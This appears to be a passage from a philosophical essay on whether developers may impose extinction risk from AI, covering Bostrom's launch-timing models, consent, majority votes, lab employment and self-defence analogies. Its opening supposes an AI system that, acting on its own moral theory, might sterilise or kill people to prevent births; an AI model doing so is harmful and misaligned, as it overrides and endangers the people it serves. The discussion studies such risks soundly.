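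If k were 10, parents would need to expect ten times as much good as bad in their child's life. A version based on consent forbids exposing a person to serious harm without her permission, which a child cannot give before she exists. An AI system that accepted either version might try to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro thinks it might even sterilise or kill them, if its rules allowed it to commit a smaller wrong now to avoid helping with larger ones later. Reducing k to about 2 would allow ordinary people to have children, but he points out that the theory then starts to resemble consequentialism.

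It would be better to reconsider what the right protects. The developer in the launch example risks the 40 years that people already have left, whereas a child with an ordinary life has not lost anything she would otherwise have had. The developer could also at least ask most of the people he endangers for their consent, but parents can't ask a child before she exists. So a right not to be exposed to risk can protect existing people, and future people who will exist anyway, without condemning parents.

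A problem with this reply is that if nobody can complain about an act that brought her into existence, then parents who knowingly have a child whose life will be nothing but agony do not wrong her. Most people would want to add that it is wrong to create a life so bad that it isn't worth living. That addition is reasonable, and it doesn't imply that most parents act wrongly, since most lives are worth living.

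D'Alessandro also discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that raises the problem of paralysis again. Driving to the shops can slightly delay other people, and so change when they conceive children and which children they have. Those children will suffer and cause suffering, and so will their descendants. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, it seems that people should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro accepts a reply from the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who holds that the reason against causing harm is especially strong only if, judged beforehand, the act makes someone more likely to suffer harm. A trip to the shops may lead to a future murder, but it is just as likely to prevent one. The launch, by contrast, increases the risk of early death for everyone alive.

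### Are opponents of risky AI inconsistent?

The writer Nicholas Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who believe in moral constraints cannot consistently oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He points out that building AGI only risks killing people, as does driving to work or talking to somebody when you might have flu. Anyone who accepts those risks has admitted that risking other people's deaths is not always wrong. He adds that "once you start arguing about which numbers to believe in", you have accepted consequentialism.

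The first half of this is right, in that someone who opposes AGI because it carries *some* risk of killing people should also oppose driving. But few people oppose AGI on that ground, and its risk is much larger. If a drive to work has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing one person, a launch at p = 10% carries the same expected deaths as eight million billion such drives, or 800 million. The driver also takes part in a practice that allows others to drive too, while the developer currently takes part in no comparable practice.

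The second half is a mistake, because people who are not consequentialists also care about numbers. A juror may wonder whether a 4% chance of innocence leaves reasonable doubt and still believe that it would be wrong to convict a man she knew to be innocent, even to prevent a riot. Jackson and Michael Smith's skier example shows that it is hard to build a limit on risk into an *absolute* prohibition, but most people who believe in rights are not absolutists.

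To be consistent, people who object to the launch only because it might kill someone should drop the objection once the risk is as low as those they accept for similar benefits. Those who would still object to a one-in-a-trillion risk must have another reason, such as that the developer is deciding for everyone without asking them.

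## Can a benefit to the people endangered justify the risk without their consent?

A developer who has asked nobody for consent can still argue that the launch is good for the people it endangers. Bostrom (2026) makes this case for building superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares it to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The patient will probably die within months if she doesn't have the surgery. She may die on the operating table, but if she survives she will have many more years in better health.

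In his view, everyone alive is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and everybody else will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might help to cure diseases and reverse ageing. Not building it is therefore risky too, and people should ask which choice gives them the longer and better life.

### A 97% risk of death

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence kept everyone at that level for good, people would live for another 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Launching at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

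(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40 / 1,400, or 97%.

The general formula also allows for quality of life. If the yearly death rate m stays constant, life expectancy is 1 / m. Let m₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is worthwhile if

(1 − x) × q₁ / m₁ > q₀ / m₀

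and therefore if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is the same 33% as in the launch example, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good. Someone who thinks a benefit must be 100 times the harm will accept less risk, but with 1,400 years at stake the limit is still 25%.

### When to operate

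A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom supposes that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting another year then spares some people who would have died in a failed launch, but others die of ordinary causes before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. Starting from 20%, it takes eight months, and if the risk is already 10%, people should launch at once. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress shortens it because there is little to wait for. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk.

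These results depend on a death rate that is much too high for the near future. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year, which would be 200 million people in the first year. But 170,000 people die each day, which is only 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, because most people are still far from old age. If the formula uses that rate, waiting another year is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 6%. The death rate will rise as people grow older, but for the first few years far fewer people would die during a delay than in the model.

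People would lose even less from a delay in the launch example, since nobody would die for 40 years. The developer could spend 39 of those years making the system safer. Each person would then be risking one remaining year instead of 40, for the same gain of 20 years.

Bostrom next considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount each year by 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years to them, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk therefore falls from 97% to 44%, which is why discounting usually favours a later launch. But if life after a successful launch would be far better, discounting can favour an earlier one, because impatient people will want that life to start soon.

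He also allows for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He uses a curve from health economics in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. Without discounting, someone with those preferences would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of living twice as long. Real people may be much more cautious. If he adds the 3% discount rate, a life twice as good and a starting risk of 50%, and again assumes that research removes 10% of the risk a year, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of 21%.

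The case for a pause comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can finally test the system itself. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk is about 10%. Because safety improves so quickly during the pause, it can even make sense to hurry through the earlier research to reach it. Developers should also adjust the launch date as they learn more, launching sooner if safety tests go well and later if they go badly. If anti-ageing medicine arrived without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer.

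### What the models leave out

Bostrom acknowledges that his models count only the interests of people now alive and leave out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, lead to totalitarian enforcement, or become a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

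The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom argue for haste while still being able to deny it. That complaint about tactics is hard to judge, but Häggström also objects that most people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom does discuss people who care about others, and suggests that the concern of the old for their grandchildren and the concern of the young for their grandparents may roughly cancel out. That is plausible if the only question is timing, but it doesn't help with extinction, which would also destroy whatever people hoped to leave behind.

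The models also treat very different disasters as equal. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could be the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. So a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would also roughly break even. Hardly anyone would accept that, even though the survivors could have children and rebuild. A defender might reply that killing most people for the benefit of the rest is worse than a gamble that everyone shares, but this reply relies on something like rights, which the models do not include.

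Bostrom also gives little weight to the loss of human control. He notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, and says that on his assumptions the highest tolerable chance of creating one is plausibly 100%. On this view, losing self-government matters only if it makes people's lives shorter or less pleasant.

### A patient who refuses

Surgery is an awkward comparison for an argument that leaves out consent. Suppose an operation has a 90% chance of success and the patient will certainly die without it. If she is conscious and competent and refuses, the surgeon may not operate, even if he is right about what is best for her. *Autonomy* (2021) notes that respect for patients' autonomy has been central to modern bioethics. Informed consent is a large part of that respect. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent.

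Bostrom's defenders might say that people *would* consent if they understood the choice. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives the most useful account of when hypothetical consent is enough. He starts with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors may give it to her, apparently because she would agree if she were awake. There are two well-known objections to this explanation. The first is that consent is the exercise of a power, and someone who would have exercised a power has not exercised it, just as a runner who would have won does not get the medal. The second is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. If the patient would agree because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

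Enoch replies to the second objection with another unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. She would benefit just as much from surviving, but most people will think her convictions make some difference to what the doctors may do. Her convictions matter because they would lead her to refuse, so another faith that led her to refuse would count in the same way.

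Enoch answers the first objection by arguing that actual consent protects two things. One is a person's ability to live by her own deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect this too, because doctors who do what a patient would want respect her commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the final say over certain matters. If Enoch asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter keeps it from him for the sake of his health, she does not threaten his deepest commitments, but she overrides a decision that is his to make. She could not defend this by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

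A conscious patient has sovereignty even if he refuses treatment out of an anxiety he regards as alien to him. Enoch thinks sovereignty is also very important in politics, because a dictatorship whose policies matched everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate.

This seems right, and it counts against the developer. The people he endangers are awake, and ageing is not so urgent that he has no time to ask them. Hypothetical consent might be enough if an asteroid were about to hit the Earth and only an immediate launch could stop it, because the public, like the unconscious patient, could not be asked in time.

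It is also hard to know what other people would agree to. Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that old people value their lives. More than two thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time. The study also suggests that a developer is unlikely to guess correctly what eight billion strangers would say about risking their lives.

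An act that improves everyone's prospects can still require their consent. A patient who refuses an operation has a complaint if the surgeon goes ahead, even if the operation improves her prospects. Governments sometimes act for people's benefit without asking each of them, as when they chlorinate drinking water. But the risk from chlorine is tiny, voters can replace the officials responsible, and people who dislike it can drink something else. None of this is true when a company launches a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

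### The old and the young

Even if nobody needs to consent, no single launch date is best for everyone. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

His formula shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose that the risk starts at 50%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and each person's own death rate is constant. Someone who can expect to live 10 more years does best with a launch after about four months, when the risk is still 48%. Someone who can expect 70 more years does best with a launch after 14 years, when the risk is 11%. The best date for the average person is after 9.4 years. The first person will probably be dead by then, and the second would face a risk of nearly 19%.

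Many people think that policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom suggests that this would usually favour an earlier launch, since the old and sick have less time left, and people in poor countries can also expect fewer remaining years on average, despite being younger. He also considers the view that a person who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life, so the young have the most to lose and the launch should come much later. He rejects this view because extra years in youthful health would be worth having at any age.

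He is probably right about the value of those years. But giving priority to the worst off normally means giving them more help, and here it means exposing other people to a greater danger of death. A surgeon whose dying patient cannot wait is not allowed to operate on the healthy people in the next ward as well, even if the operation would eventually do them good. If, as Thomson believes, the strength of a claim depends on how much its holder stands to lose, young people have the strongest claims against an early launch.

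### Do the dying have a claim to the technology?

People who will die without superintelligence may think this argument ignores their rights. If they had a claim to be saved, blocking the launch would infringe it. The usual reply is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A developer whose system fails kills people, whereas someone who declines to build it only lets people die of old age.

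The reply works for a developer who decides not to launch, but less well for a government that stops him. If a passer-by is about to throw a rope to a drowning man, a third person who holds the passer-by back does something much worse than failing to help. People who hope to live longer could say that a ban does the same to them.

Suppose instead that the passer-by can reach the drowning man only by driving a lorry across a crowded beach. Anyone may stop the passer-by, even though the man will then drown. Even if the man has a claim to be saved, he has no claim that others be put in serious danger to save him. The launch is more like the lorry case than the rope case, and it also endangers the people it might save.

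This depends on the size of the danger. If the passer-by has to drive carefully down an empty road, he might still hit someone, but nobody may stop him for that reason. Similarly, the complaint against a ban becomes stronger as p falls. About 62 million people would die during a year's delay, and an earlier launch might have saved some of them. If the delay halved a 10% risk, it would reduce the expected deaths from a failed launch by 400 million. If it halved a risk of one in a million, it would reduce them by only about 4,000, and people who died during that year would have been wronged if the launch would have saved them.

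The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters less when the danger and the benefit fall on the same person. A patient may sensibly accept a 10% chance that the surgeon will kill her if her disease is more likely to kill her without the operation. This gives her a reason to agree to the operation, but it does not entitle the surgeon to agree for her.

### A 2% chance of extinction

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with an example in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would of course say no.

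He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release its GPT-5 model. The benefits of GPT-5 were much larger than five minutes saved, but the possible harm was also much larger, and nobody had a reliable estimate of its probability. The driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman did not ask the people GPT-5 might harm. The Manhattan Project had not asked the public either. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but could not completely rule it out, and the test went ahead.

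No sensible person demands zero risk, so people must be willing to accept some chance of extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept this risk because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no number for himself, but thinks the present risk is in double digits of percent and far above what he would accept.

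He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance that humanity would survive n releases would be 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases that is

0.98³⁵ = 49%

so extinction would be slightly more likely than survival. With several companies releasing models every year, 35 releases would not take long. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06%. Real releases are not independent, because a model that does no harm is some evidence that similar ones are safe. Even so, Aaronson's figure was for AI development as a whole, and it would be a mistake to use it as a licence for each release.

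Aaronson is entitled to choose a Faust parameter, the level of risk he would accept, for himself but not for anyone else. Patients are likewise entitled to choose how risky an operation to have. If eight billion people each have their own parameter, and somebody's is zero, we have to decide whose should count.

### Vetoes and votes

In medicine, each patient decides for herself whether the benefit justifies the risk. Häggström explains why this is hard to extend to technologies that affect everyone. If every person on Earth could veto a project, one refusal would stop it, and the kind of technological progress that has made people richer would end. But if people have no veto, they cannot opt out, and saying that they have given informed consent would be misleading. He takes this second point from Hansson, who holds that the right not to be exposed to risk can give way to a fair social practice.

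Häggström's alternative is collective consent. He wants democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he says the least one can ask for is the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Unlike a decision by a company, a majority vote gives everyone a say. This partly meets the concern for sovereignty, because when a group can make only one choice for all its members, an equal vote may be as much control as each can have. Letting any one person veto the choice would not leave everyone in control either, since that person could block billions who wanted to go ahead.

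A majority cannot waive other people's claims. If nine patients on a ward agree to a dangerous treatment, the surgeon may not give it to the tenth, who has not agreed. On the infringement account of rights, those who voted against the launch keep their full claim not to be killed, and the vote can at most help to justify infringing it. The risk must therefore be low enough to impose on people who voted no. Democracies have imposed much larger risks on unwilling citizens by conscripting them to fight, but the usual justification is an attack on the country, and the lack of twenty extra years of life is not a comparable emergency.

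An election in the United States would also consult only about 4% of the people at risk, and children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote at all. Voters would need a fair idea of p to make an informed decision, and they would have to get it from experts who disagree, many of whom work for companies that want to go ahead. People who lose an ordinary election can try again in a few years, but after a failed launch there would be no later election. These are good reasons to require strong evidence of safety before anybody votes, and then more than a bare majority.

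### Strong public buy-in

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it.

The second condition would apply even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was perfectly safe. Societies have not usually required inventors to win public support, as with the printing press, and a majority that simply disliked new technology could have used such a rule to stop many good things. The condition is easier to defend for a technology that might permanently change who governs the world, since people might not want that change even if it didn't endanger their lives. The statement doesn't specify how strong the support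 must be or whose support counts, so its signatories could disagree about whether a particular vote had met the condition.

According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed the same institute's letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signers chose themselves, so their signatures cannot show what the public thinks. The same paper argues that opinion surveys show worry about uncontrolled AI well beyond the research community, but people can worry about a technology and still want it, just as many people who are afraid of flying still choose to fly.

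Survey answers would depend heavily on the wording of the question. "Should companies be allowed to build AI that might kill everyone?" leaves out the benefits, while "Would you like a treatment that could let you live for 1,400 years?" leaves out the danger. A better question would give the size of both the benefit and the risk, and include the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Häggström predicts that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would refuse even 1%, let alone 95%, and think you were crazy to ask. This is a guess, but it seems a better one than the roughly 90% that Bostrom's curve implies without discounting.

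Even an excellent survey would provide only evidence of hypothetical consent, not consent itself, because researchers question perhaps 2,000 people and infer what everyone else would have said. If most respondents would refuse, the developer has a strong reason not to launch, because he can no longer claim to be doing what people want. Even if most would accept, he still has to ask everyone who wasn't surveyed.

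### Working for a company that imposes the risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith believes the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that ideally no single government should be able to either, though he is less sure that this is achievable. In November 2025 he nevertheless left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, for a job at Anthropic helping to decide the character and values of its Claude models.

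Carlsmith does not think medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. He believes that even people who care only about themselves and the near future would probably be better off delaying superintelligence for at least a few years. The only good justification he sees for trying to build it now is that somebody else will do so anyway. He supports international restrictions that would bind every company, including his employer. But he has not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, mainly because he is unsure what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need.

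His reasons for joining are mostly about results. A leading AI company can do safety research on the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors. He thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic in it, and believes his own work there could do good even if he is wrong. He acknowledges that working there might distort his judgement, and that owning shares would give him a financial reason to put the company's success ahead of safety. He planned to accept the shares for the time being and keep the decision under review.

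Someone can consistently want a law to stop every company and think that little would change if one company stopped alone. Similarly, a doctor who cannot prevent a hospital from operating on patients without their consent might join the team to make the operation less dangerous. Her presence could save lives, and she may be right to join. But the patients still have not consented, and the hospital cannot cite her good intentions as a reason to proceed.

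The argument that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway has a similar limit. It might show that a careful company makes everyone safer than if only reckless companies were building it. But each company can say the same about its rivals, and the people at risk have given none of them permission. If Carlsmith is right that the benefits do not justify the danger, a company that relies on this argument should want its rivals to stop, and should be willing to stop when they do.

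## Does a right of self-defence imply a right that dangerous technologies not be created?

Someone who objects to the launch may not want to discuss consent or expected benefits at all. She may say that she has a right to defend herself against anything that would kill her, so nobody has a right to build it. Written out in full, her argument has five steps:

1. A person may use force against an unjust threat to kill or subjugate her.
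2. She may do so because she has a claim-right that others not kill or subjugate her.
3. Creating a certain technology threatens that claim.
4. Anyone who has a duty not to infringe a claim also has a duty not to threaten it.
5. Therefore, other people have a duty to her not to create the technology.

She would probably leave out the fourth step because it sounds obvious, but it causes most of the trouble.

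### What a permission to fight back can prove

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes would reject the second step of her argument. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined the right of nature as each man's liberty to use his own power, as he sees fit, to preserve his own life. As Feinberg noted, such a liberty imposes no duty on anyone else, so it gives her no grounds for complaint against the people who build the technology.

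John Locke offers her a better starting point. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he wrote that it is reasonable and just that "I should have a right to destroy that which threatens me with destruction". He reasoned that the law of nature requires people to preserve mankind as far as they can, and to put the safety of the innocent first when they cannot save everyone. A man who forms a settled intention to kill someone has broken that law, and so exposes himself to being killed. He was therefore under a duty before his victim did anything.

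Locke extended the right of self-defence to threats against freedom. Someone who gained absolute power over another man without his consent could do whatever he liked with him, including kill him. The victim may therefore treat an attempt to gain such power as a threat to his life, since his freedom is the "fence" that protects it. This argument also fits a developer who plans to rule the world through his system, even benevolently, because Locke says that an aggressor's "pretence" makes no difference. It fits less well if the developer only risks losing control of the system, since he does not intend to take anybody's life or freedom.

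Thomson's account of self-defence allows a victim to kill someone who does not intend any harm. She argued in 1991 that a victim may kill an attacker because the attacker will otherwise violate the victim's right not to be killed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Self-Defense*, 2021). She applied this even to a woman blown down a well by the wind, who will crush a man trapped at the bottom unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. The woman has no right to kill him, so on Thomson's view she has a duty not to, and she will breach that duty if she lands on him.

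Critics object that a falling stone has no right to kill anyone either, yet it would be absurd to say that a stone violates rights. Thomson could reply that only moral agents have duties. She would find it harder to explain why a trapped man may not kill an innocent person who happens to be blocking his escape from a fire. He may presumably kill someone who blocks it out of malice, but if it doesn't matter whether the falling woman acts, it is unclear why malice should matter. But these disputes are about people who cannot help what they do, whereas someone who creates a technology has chosen to create it.

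Locke and Thomson both hold that a victim may fight back because the attacker is about to breach a duty not to kill. So if people have a duty not to create a technology, it must come from the victim's claim not to be killed, not from the permission to defend oneself. Some philosophers think that the trapped man may kill the falling woman because each person may give extra weight to his or her own life. On their view she may shoot back, so each may kill the other and neither has a duty to let the other live. Conversely, everyone has a duty not to kill a baby, who cannot defend itself, or a strict pacifist, who thinks self-defence is wrong.

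The philosopher Cetty, in *Self Defense Claim Rights and Guns*, argues that we can explain why it is wrong to interfere with someone's self-defence without supposing a separate right of self-defence. This is plausible, because someone who holds down a murderer's victim helps the murderer, and the victim's claim not to be killed seems enough to explain why that is wrong.

### The people who make the arrows

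Even if everyone has a claim not to be killed, creating a weapon is not killing. Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, points out that we do not normally prohibit activities, such as selling kitchen knives, that only make it easier for someone else to decide to do wrong. Weeramantry (1993), in *The Impact of Technology on Human Rights*, describes scientists who make a similar defence, saying that they are only pursuing the truth and that anyone who misuses their discoveries is to blame. Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, thought this ignored a scientist's responsibility to ask what the work is for. An engineer can use the same principles to construct a public building or a torture chamber, and ought to find out which the client wants.

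A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him. Andy is shooting poisoned arrows at a victim. Annabel makes the arrows, and Annika dips them in poison and hands them to Andy. If the victim can save herself only by shooting Annabel or Annika, it seems permissible for her to do so, although neither woman has fired at anyone. The case is a good reason to doubt Gewirth's principle of the intervening action, which would clear both women of responsibility because Andy knowingly decides to shoot each arrow.

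Some philosophers hold that suppliers are liable only if they are working together with the attacker. This gives the right answer about the arrows, but it would excuse a chemist who sells poison to anyone who asks and takes no interest in what happens next, even though he may be just as sure as Annika that people will die.

A more reasonable view is that enabling harm is usually less serious than doing it. Suppose a criminal threatens to kill a woman unless she shoots an innocent stranger. In a second version, he threatens to kill her unless she tells him the code to a safe containing the gun he will use to kill the stranger. Someone who accepts the distinction can say that she may give up the code but may not shoot. However, she is acting to save her own life, and most inventors have no such excuse.

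The distinction between creating and using a technology does not help a developer who flicks the switch himself. It might help someone who built the system and left it switched off. But he would still have to consider who else could get hold of it, and for how long. Suppose nine states have a weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of using it in any given year. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one state uses it within 50 years is

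1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰ = 36%

Any single decision to use the weapon is very unlikely, but its inventors had good reason to expect that one might be made.

### Threats that may come to nothing

Step 4 is false as it stands, because it would forbid even careful driving. Much like Hansson, the philosopher Jonathan Quong holds that careful driving is a justified practice, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it. Jeff McMahan thinks that if a careful driver loses control of her car, the pedestrian she is about to hit may kill her to save himself, because she chose to do something she knew was risky. But he does not suggest that pedestrians may destroy cars whose drivers are in full control.

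A threat doesn't have to be certain, though. Suppose five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner unjustly. Only one of them has real bullets, and none of them knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and shooting any one of the men would scare off the rest. It seems he may shoot one, although there is an 80% chance that the man he shoots could not have hurt him. Unlike the riflemen, the developer is not trying to kill anyone, but the case does show that a one-in-five chance of death can be enough to threaten a claim. Step 4 should therefore refer to serious risks that are not part of a justified practice, and its defenders have to say which risks those are.

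A creator might also argue that his work makes no difference because others would build the technology without him. In one hypothetical case, a murderer holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers, each hoping to earn $20, pour in one litre of water apiece, and a hundred litres are enough to drown the victim. Each helper can truthfully make the same argument, because the victim would have drowned without his litre. Yet it seems that the victim is permitted to kill one of them if this is the only way to escape, so the helpers were presumably not at liberty to pour.

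### Arming against a rival

The creators of a dangerous technology can appeal to self-defence too. Hobbes named diffidence, or distrust, as one of the three main causes of quarrel, and said that it makes men attack for their own safety. *Private Guns and Public Safety* (Cetty, Blog of the APA, 2025) describes how this works with handguns. A handgun protects its owner only while threats are fairly rare and mild. If violence spreads and people arm themselves, they give others a reason to do the same, and everyone ends up in more danger. A company or government that builds a dangerous technology because its rivals are building one is in the same position.

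If self-defence is only a liberty, nobody can object to this. But if it rests on a claim, it matters whom the defence endangers. Suppose that Andy attacks Victor, and Victor can save himself only with a grenade that will also injure a bystander, Billy. Victor may do a good deal of harm to Andy, who is responsible for the attack. Harming Billy is much harder to justify because he still has all his rights. The good Victor achieves must be far greater than the harm to Billy.

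Victor could wear a bulletproof vest without endangering anyone. A developer who launches a system that might kill everyone in order to protect himself from a rival has about eight billion Billys to consider. He would have to show that he was making *them* much safer, which depends on whether his launch would actually stop the rival. If he launches at a 5% risk and the rival then launches anyway at 10%, the chance that everyone dies is

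1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%

So the developer would have made things worse for the people he said he was protecting, and for himself.

### The first test: guns

Both sides of the gun debate appeal to the right of self-defence. Many people want guns to protect themselves, and many others want protection from people with guns. McMahan argued in *A Challenge to Gun Rights* that the state may ban guns. At the time, about 30 people a day were dying in gun homicides in the United States.

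Huemer argues that a government may not ban guns even if the ban would prevent several times as many deaths as it caused. He imagines that a killer breaks into a house where two people are staying. One of them reaches for the gun beside his bed, but the other grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the first man to death. The person who took the gun has not killed anyone, but what he did seems almost as bad as murder. According to Huemer, a government that bans guns does the same thing to everyone who would otherwise have used one to fight off an attacker. Nobody may commit a murder to prevent several killings, so Huemer would say that a ban was wrong even if it prevented 5,000 killings a year and led to 1,000 others. He doesn't think the right is absolute, but he thinks the benefits would have to be many times greater than the harms.

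Huemer also doubts that a ban would save lives on balance. He cites a 1993 survey suggesting that Americans use guns in self-defence 2.5 million times a year, and that in 400,000 of these cases the user thinks the gun almost certainly saved a life. Critics reply that a few false answers can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of a rare event. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette claimed that for every life-threatening attack stopped with a gun, nearly 43 people in similar households die from a gunshot. Huemer points out that the study behind this figure counted only the attackers who died, not those who ran away, and that 37 of the 43 deaths were suicides. In a later essay, *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, he calls the overall evidence inconclusive, which he thinks is enough to rule out a ban.

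Supporters of gun control can question how important the right to own a gun is. Free speech and freedom of religion are part of living well, whatever else a person wants from life, whereas a gun is at most a means to safety. Guns, unlike cars, are also designed to do harm. Most people, including many who defend gun rights, accept that the state may forbid released felons to own guns, although most felons would never shoot anyone. They therefore accept that the state may take away a means of self-defence because of what some of its owners would probably do. This shows that a statistical danger can override the right, though not that the state may disarm everyone.

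Nicholas Dixon, in *Handguns, Philosophers, and the Right to Self-Defense* (2011), and McMahan both reply that a ban would not violate the right of self-defence, because it would make each person safer. McMahan notes that the state may keep guns from prisoners, even though they live among unusually violent people, cannot count on a guard being nearby, and have not forfeited their right to resist a murderer. McMahan argues that this is because the right of self-defence derives from a more basic right to physical security, and prisoners are more secure when only the guards are armed. In 2011 the American murder rate was 4.7 per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 3 per 100,000 in local jails over the previous decade. McMahan thinks that banning guns is more like disarming both an attacker and the victim, and then protecting the victim, than like taking a gun from someone under attack.

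The philosopher Lester Hunt, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, objects that McMahan's account abolishes the right of self-defence. If people have only a right to be safe, then anyone who makes them safe has given them all they are entitled to, and they have no further right to act for themselves. The objection has some force. If the system protected the survivors of a failed launch perfectly from each other, they might be physically safer than anyone has ever been, but they would have no defence against the system. A defender of the account could reply that people at the mercy of such a system are not really secure. Locke would have agreed, but on that view security has to include some power to resist.

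Huemer himself replies that a ban would not make *each* person safer. A woman whose violent ex-husband outweighs her by 70 pounds is worse off if neither of them can buy a gun. The government may not know who such people are, but Huemer thinks this does not excuse it. If a man ties up a family of five where he knows wolves roam, and the wolves eat the mother, he is no less guilty because he didn't know which family member would die. In another case, a sheriff can prevent a riot only by framing an innocent villager. If he may not frame a man he knows, he surely may not pick a number plate and fabricate evidence against the car's owner without finding out who that is.

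Crummett and Swenson, in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, agree that some people would be less safe under a ban. They think a ban should be judged by each person's chance of staying safe, given what the government knows. They borrow a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare in which six people are locked in identical suitcases, five on a trolley track and one on a footbridge above it. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge will stop the trolley and save the other five. Nobody knows who is where, so each person has a five-in-six chance of living if you push and a one-in-six chance if you don't. Anyone who cared about any one of them would want you to push. They add that the government should provide for special circumstances as far as it can, which would presumably let the woman with the violent ex-husband keep a gun.

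This answers the wolves case, because tying people up in a forest doesn't improve anybody's chances. The number plate case is harder, because each villager might be more likely to suffer in the riot than to be the person the sheriff frames, so Crummett and Swenson's reasoning seems to support the sheriff. A believer in double effect could reply that the sheriff's plan requires an innocent person to suffer, while a gun ban works best if nobody is attacked. But Crummett and Swenson are sceptical of that distinction, and in their own suitcase case the person on the bridge has to die for the plan to work. On balance, Huemer gives a strong argument for exemptions from a gun ban. His argument that a ban must save many times more lives than are lost because of it is weaker, at least if the state protects the people it disarms.

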